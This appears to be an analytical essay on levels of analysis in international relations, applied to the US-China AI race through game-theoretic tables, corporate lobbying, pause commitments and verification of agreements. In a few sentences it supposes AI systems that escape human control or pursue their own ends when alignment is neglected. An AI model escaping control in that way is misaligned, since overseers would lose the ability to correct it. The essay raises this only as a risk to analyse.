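| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Across periods, the number of states at war rises exactly in step with the number in alliances. Yet no allied state ever fought, while states outside alliances were at war in 6 of 30 cases. The correlation describes the system as a whole, so it cannot show which states fight or whether joining an alliance makes a state more likely to fight. The alliances may still have caused the wars, perhaps by frightening the states left out.

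Researchers can easily make this mistake because they often calculate figures for the system by adding up figures for states. Moul gives the total number of deaths in wars between states as a simple example. He also notes that the relationship between alliances and war varies among states, so even a correct average may not describe any particular state.

### Causes that cross levels

A domestic cause of war may itself result from international pressure, so a cause does not always belong to a single level. In *The second image reversed*, Gourevitch (1978) argues that war and trade shape states' political systems. His classic example is the contrast between England and Prussia. The Channel protected England from invasion, so it could rely on a navy, which a ruler cannot easily use against his own subjects. Prussia lay on an open plain with no natural borders. In the seventeenth century its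 ruler, the Great Elector, persuaded the country's representative assemblies, known as the Estates, to let him form a standing army with its own finances under his direct control. The army and the crown gained influence they would not have had in a safer country.

Trade had similar effects. When farm and factory prices fell sharply after 1873, landowners and industrialists in France and Germany won high tariffs. Gourevitch argues that the tariffs strengthened the French republic and stabilised Bismarck's new empire.

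English liberals blamed the First World War on German militarism, a second-image cause. If Germany's exposed position helped to produce that militarism, part of the militarism's effect also belongs to the third image. A researcher who compared only states with the same kind of government would then miss some of the international system's influence, because that influence works partly through the kind of government a state has. Nobody can therefore divide the causes of a war into three shares that add up to the whole.

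Comparing two countries that differ in many ways gives weak evidence of how much geography matters. Poland was also exposed, but it did not build a centralised state with a strong army, and its neighbours partitioned it. Outside pressure may harm a state that fails to adapt, but it does not ensure that the state will adapt. Gourevitch himself says that outside pressure rarely determines the result completely, except under occupation, and that scholars should therefore study international and domestic politics together.

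Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, thinks it fruitless to debate whether domestic politics determines international relations or the reverse. His answer is "Both, sometimes", and he asks when and how. A leader who needs approval at home for an agreement has to negotiate with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time. One of his cases is the Versailles Treaty, which Woodrow Wilson negotiated in Paris but could not get through the United States Senate.

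Fearon's bargaining model shows how much approval at home can matter. In the earlier example, any division that gave state A between 0.7 and 0.9 of the prize was better for both sides than war. Suppose A's legislature will approve nothing below 0.85. The possible deals shrink to between 0.85 and 0.9, which helps A. If the legislature insists on 0.95, no deal remains, even though both governments would prefer a deal to war. The balance of power is the same in both cases. Milne's *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2011) uses archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's model. Evidence from a single negotiation can show that the model does not always fit, but it cannot show how often the model does fit.

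States and the system also shape each other's character. Martin Hollis and Steve Smith described the level-of-analysis problem as a series of contests between the system and the state, the state and its bureaucracy, and the bureaucracy and the individual. They connected these to a wider debate over whether social structures or the people and groups within them come first. Wendt (1992), in *Levels of analysis vs. agents and structures*, replied that these are separate problems. The level-of-analysis problem concerns what explains a state's behaviour when its character and aims are taken as given. The agent-structure problem concerns how states come to have that character and those aims, and how their actions in turn create the system.

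Prussia illustrates the difference. Pressure from its neighbours made it a military state, and its wars of the 1860s and 1870 then united Germany and changed the system for other states. Hollis and Smith objected that a theory such as Waltz's could also treat the system as determining what states want. It could, but it would then have to explain how the system produces those aims, whereas Waltz mostly assumes that states want to survive.

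### Can one model join the levels?

Jepperson and Meyer (2021) complain that many social scientists still stick to a single level, especially the individual, instead of reasoning across several. Ray tries to reason across levels using the democratic peace. He reports that in 1989 Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali found three different patterns in the same history. Democracies were no less prone to conflict than other states, they rarely if ever fought one another, and the number of disputes rose with the share of democracies in the world.

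These findings do not contradict one another. Ten states form 45 pairs. Suppose that in any year two democracies never fight, two autocracies have a 1% chance of fighting, and a democracy and an autocracy have a 4% chance.

| Democracies among ten states | Mixed pairs | Autocratic pairs | Expected wars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 16 | 28 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 1.10 |
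| 8 | 16 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nils Petter Gleditsch and Håvard Hegre argued in 1997 that war becomes more common at first as democracy spreads, even though democracies never fight one another, because the number of mixed pairs (one democracy and one autocracy) grows. Their argument depends on mixed pairs being especially dangerous, and Ray's preliminary count of wars from 1816 to 1992 casts doubt on this assumption. Democracies were about as likely as autocracies to start wars against autocracies, and autocracies attacked one another more often than they attacked democracies, relative to the number of opportunities. If mixed pairs were only as dangerous as pairs of autocracies, every new democracy after the first would reduce the expected number of wars.

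Ray proposes two ways of combining the levels. The first is to assume that leaders want above all to stay in power. Domestic and foreign dangers then both matter because they threaten a leader's hold on power, though they may matter differently to a leader who faces elections. The second is to record each state's conduct towards each other state separately, so that an attack by A on B is distinct from an attack by B on A. Ray compares the usual practice of recording only that two states fought to studying crime without distinguishing perpetrators from victims.

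Counting this way also lets researchers look for effects of the whole system. Suppose democracies become more aggressive towards autocracies as their share of states grows. There are 16 ways for a democracy to attack an autocracy when there are two democracies and eight autocracies, and also 16 when there are eight democracies and two autocracies. If such attacks are more common in the second case, the number of opportunities cannot be the reason. Ray would compare the actual number of attacks with the number expected from the opportunities alone, and see whether the difference grows with the share of democracies.

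Ray's method meets Singer's demand for a translation between levels more than it refutes him. Ray specifies how the conduct of states adds up to a total for the system, and he treats any remainder as a separate finding that needs its own explanation. So far he offers only conjectures about that explanation, such as that democracies quarrel more among themselves once they have fewer common enemies. His method also requires researchers to decide who started each war, which is easy for Germany's attack on Poland in 1939 but much harder when both sides mobilise out of fear.

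Gourevitch's argument creates a further difficulty, because Ray takes each state's form of government as given in his counts. West Germany and Japan became democracies after losing a war and being occupied. A researcher who finds fewer wars after 1945 in a world with more democracies therefore has to ask how much democracy contributed to the peace, since the outcome of the Second World War may have helped produce both.

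## What do the three images show about the AI race between the United States and China?

Writers on artificial intelligence seldom use Waltz's scheme by name, but Coker (2018), in *Still ‘the human thing’?*, does. He thinks Waltz's first image is outdated because it dates from 1959, when people believed that only humans could play chess or fly a plane. He also faults Waltz for thinking that people's fate depends mainly on their relations with one another rather than with their technology. Coker asks whether AI could be a "fourth image", but he is writing about war and human agency, not about the United States and China. Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2019), in *Algorithms at War*, ask how AI will change military power. They cite both Waltz and Singer but use the military division into tactics, operations and strategy instead of images or levels.

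Most writers on the US-China rivalry don't use Waltz's images to explain it. Sorting their explanations into the three images is therefore an interpretation, and some explanations fit more than one.

AI that works inside a state fits within Waltz's existing images. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a set of articles on AI in decisions to go to war. A system that advises a president on such a decision does the work of a general staff, so its influence belongs with the first two images. A system that escaped human control and pursued its own ends would not fit Waltz's scheme, in which every participant is a person or a state.

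### An arms race or a technology race?

People use "AI race" for two contests. In one, the United States and China compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In the other, they compete to put AI to use in their economies and armed forces.

The AI race between the United States and China is not an arms race in the strict sense, in which rivals build up weapons against each other. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system, though they accept that a technology race could include an arms race in military AI. Paul Scharre, an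 American defence analyst, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the two countries are competing to adopt AI and to gain military advantage, but that this is "clearly not an arms race" as academics use the term.

Spending figures support him. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is fast growth, but AI was still a small part of the department's budget of over $800 billion.

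The difference affects the risk of war. A country that is behind in using AI can catch up later, but one that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first may fear that it never will, and so has more reason to act now.

It isn't clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and judge that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to get there first. Transformer reports that China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

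American statements are much bolder than Chinese ones. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. But the government has also let Nvidia sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China, which is odd if it is trying to win that race.

China's restraint may reflect limited resources rather than a lack of ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Chinese companies have less money and fewer advanced chips than American ones, partly because the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022.

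### From a race to a war

Waltz set out to explain war, while most writing on the AI race explains a competition over technology. Rivals can race without fighting, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to the moon, so a further argument has to connect the AI race to war.

Rendall and colleagues describe several connections between AI and war. Military AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to a machine. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so each side might believe it would win. This is the problem of hidden strength that Fearon identified in 1995. The commitment problem could also arise if one state seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, because it could not credibly promise not to use it, and its rival might attack first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and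 which China claims, is an obvious place for such a war to start.

They also give reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late for a preventive attack. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Fearon himself now argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even if a superintelligence tried to neutralise it.

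In Fearon's older model, a declining state can find a lasting peace if war would be destructive enough, and war between nuclear powers would be enormously destructive. A superintelligence that could find every submarine and mobile launcher might reduce the damage to the side that had it, but a preventive attack has to come before the rival has that superintelligence, when both sides' deterrents still work. The attacker would therefore suffer the full destruction of nuclear war to avoid a danger it could not be sure of. A government might still take the risk if it believed its survival was at stake, as Rendall and colleagues think the United States was prepared to do in the Cuban missile crisis.

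*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also leaves open whether an AI race would lead to war or to stable deterrence, and calls any increase in the risk of great-power war uncertain and possibly modest. That seems about right given the current evidence.

Many people who fear the AI race worry that states in a hurry may neglect alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and lose control of what they build. Although this danger is different from war, Waltz's method can still help analysts study whether rivals can cause a disaster that neither wants.

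### The system: neither side can trust the other

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give a third-image explanation. They argue that without a central authority, states rely on their own strength because threats can appear unexpectedly and help is uncertain. The competition therefore comes from the need for security, "not from a desire for dominance".

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows when this reasoning produces a race. Two evenly matched states each decide whether to build a powerful AI carefully or to rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one rushes, it finishes first. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The winner's system is safe if it was built carefully, but if it was rushed, it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, in which case neither state gets the prize and each loses 2.

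| One state's choice | Its average result if the rival is careful | Its average result if the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Rush | 0.4 | 0 |

If each state trusts the other, both do best by being careful. If a state expects its rival to rush, it does better to rush too, since its own care would not prevent the disaster. This is a stag hunt, and a state does better by being careful only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be careful too. But if leaders think they would lose only 1 in a disaster, rushing against a careful rival is worth 0.6, so each state rushes whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 0.2, when they could have had 0.5 by being careful.

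In a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, technology races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Similarly, in the game, a state with a big enough lead could be careful and still win. In the model, investment in safety can also increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Suppose disaster in the game again means a loss of 2, but research halves its chance from 20% to 10%. Rushing against a careful rival is now worth 0.7 instead of 0.4. Two states that had trusted each other and run no risk would now both rush, and face a 10% risk of disaster. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to the alignment problem, because no state gains if its rival loses control. This is good advice if the solutions work well, but a partial solution could make the race more dangerous.

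China is a difficult case for the third-image explanation. It faces the same anarchy as the United States and is behind, so it should be trying hard to keep up. If Chinese leaders had enough chips, expected superintelligence soon and still did not pursue it, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. At present a defender can reply that they lack the chips or do not share the expectation, though the second reply means accepting that beliefs explain much of what states do. The explanation would also be weakened if the two governments could each verify the other's restraint and raced anyway.

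### The state: companies and rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, places the cause of the race inside the United States. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He makes the point more bluntly in the title of a later opinion piece, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

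Transformer describes how AI companies and investors have invoked competition with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's proposals for the 2025 AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, was running Scale AI, a company with defence contracts, when he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

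Wang may sincerely believe his argument about anarchy, and it may be correct, even though he benefits from making it. The lobbying also explains the talk of winning better than it explains government policy. Anthropic has cited the danger from China in arguing for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology abroad. Since companies on both sides of the debate over chip controls talk about winning, that talk cannot by itself explain which side the government takes.

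Another second-image explanation is regime type. Scharre says he often hears in Washington that China will automate its forces more readily because an authoritarian government does not trust its people. He doubts this, and says the Chinese officers he talks to are sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it. He does worry that China's military might take more risks with untested systems, partly because it feels behind. That worry concerns China's position relative to its rival, so it is closer to the third image.

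The state-level explanation would look weak if American policy stayed the same after the companies stopped lobbying for it, or if China began a crash programme when nobody in Washington was talking about a race. If China began one in response to American talk, both images would be right. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening of the AI Action Plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. American domestic politics had become an outside pressure on Chinese domestic politics, much as Gourevitch described. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

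### Individuals: what leaders believe

Leaders' beliefs also matter in the game. A leader who expects a disaster to bring a loss of 2 can be persuaded to be careful, but one who expects a loss of 1 cannot, even though both face the same rival under the same anarchy.

American policy has changed with the people in charge, which the absence of world government can't explain. Senior officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage, so they tried to deny China advanced chips. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". His colleague David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips.

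But a new president brings new officials, donors and allies as well as new beliefs, so the second image could also explain the change. Researchers can't use accidents of birth to separate the two explanations, as Dube and Harish did for monarchs, and they have only a handful of leaders to compare.

The companies' history gives less support to the first image. Transformer reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, yet their company now builds some of the most powerful models. If executives with very different fears keep making similar decisions, their personalities explain little. The first image would gain support if a company changed course after replacing its chief executive while its competitors and investors stayed the same.

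### Can one company hold back?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, cited this decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Waltz's four questions about peace proposals are useful here, though war is not the only danger.

A company can carry out a pause, since it controls its own training runs. A pause addresses the cause of the danger if the danger comes from the company's own next model, but not if it comes from a rival's. A company that pauses while expecting others to rush is in the position of the careful state in the game, which gets the worst result in the table.

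That reasoning treats companies as if they operated in anarchy. Waltz himself compared states to firms in a market, but American AI companies have a government above them. They are more like the teamsters who fought the Pennsylvania pipelines, because a government can impose a decision on all of them at once. California's legislature passed a safety-testing bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Ferguson (2026), a historian who distinguishes a race among a few companies from a race between two superpowers, notes that the federal government has resisted the states' initiatives and left the matter to Congress. If American companies race because no law restrains them, American politics is the cause.

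Opponents of regulation answer that American law does not bind Chinese companies. This is true, and it reflects what Waltz calls anarchy, the absence of a government above states. How much it matters depends on how close Chinese companies are to American ones. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Money is a crude measure, but it suggests that an American company's most dangerous competitors are mainly other American companies. If so, a law binding all of them would remove much of the competitive pressure, which a promise by one company cannot do.

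Waltz's last question, about other goals, applies both to pausing and to continuing. If a company pauses alone, it gives up revenue and may let a less careful company take the lead. Continuing gives its rivals one more reason to hurry, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Can governments agree to hold back?

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

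The signatories can carry out the Paris Call, mainly because it requires so little of them. Warnings about incidents may well prevent accidents. But if distrust between Washington and Beijing drives the race, an agreement that includes neither government cannot remove that distrust. Guterres's proposal addresses it more directly but depends on the consent of the states it would restrain, and, as with world government, the need for it does not mean they will consent.

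An agreement can work without a world government, however. If leaders put the loss from a disaster at only 1, they rush, because rushing against a careful rival is worth 0.6 and being careful is worth 0.5. Suppose inspectors sometimes catch a rushing state early enough for its rival to rush too and draw level. A state caught this way gets only 0.2. If inspectors catch more than one cheat in four, cheating is worth less than being careful. This requires no punishment and no authority above the two states, only that each can see what the other is doing.

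Monitoring is the hard part of an agreement to limit AI development. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring required, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan that nevertheless calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

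The two governments have at least been in contact. In the spring, Transformer noted a report that they were considering official discussions of AI, led by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials defended distillation in talks in July. Distillation is the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs, and American officials regard it as a way of copying American technology.

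Nuclear history suggests that Bessent's position would make a bargain harder. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. Even this successful treaty had a drawback relevant to Waltz's fourth question, since it divided the world into states that may have the weapons and states that may not. A deal between the two leading AI powers could create a similar division.
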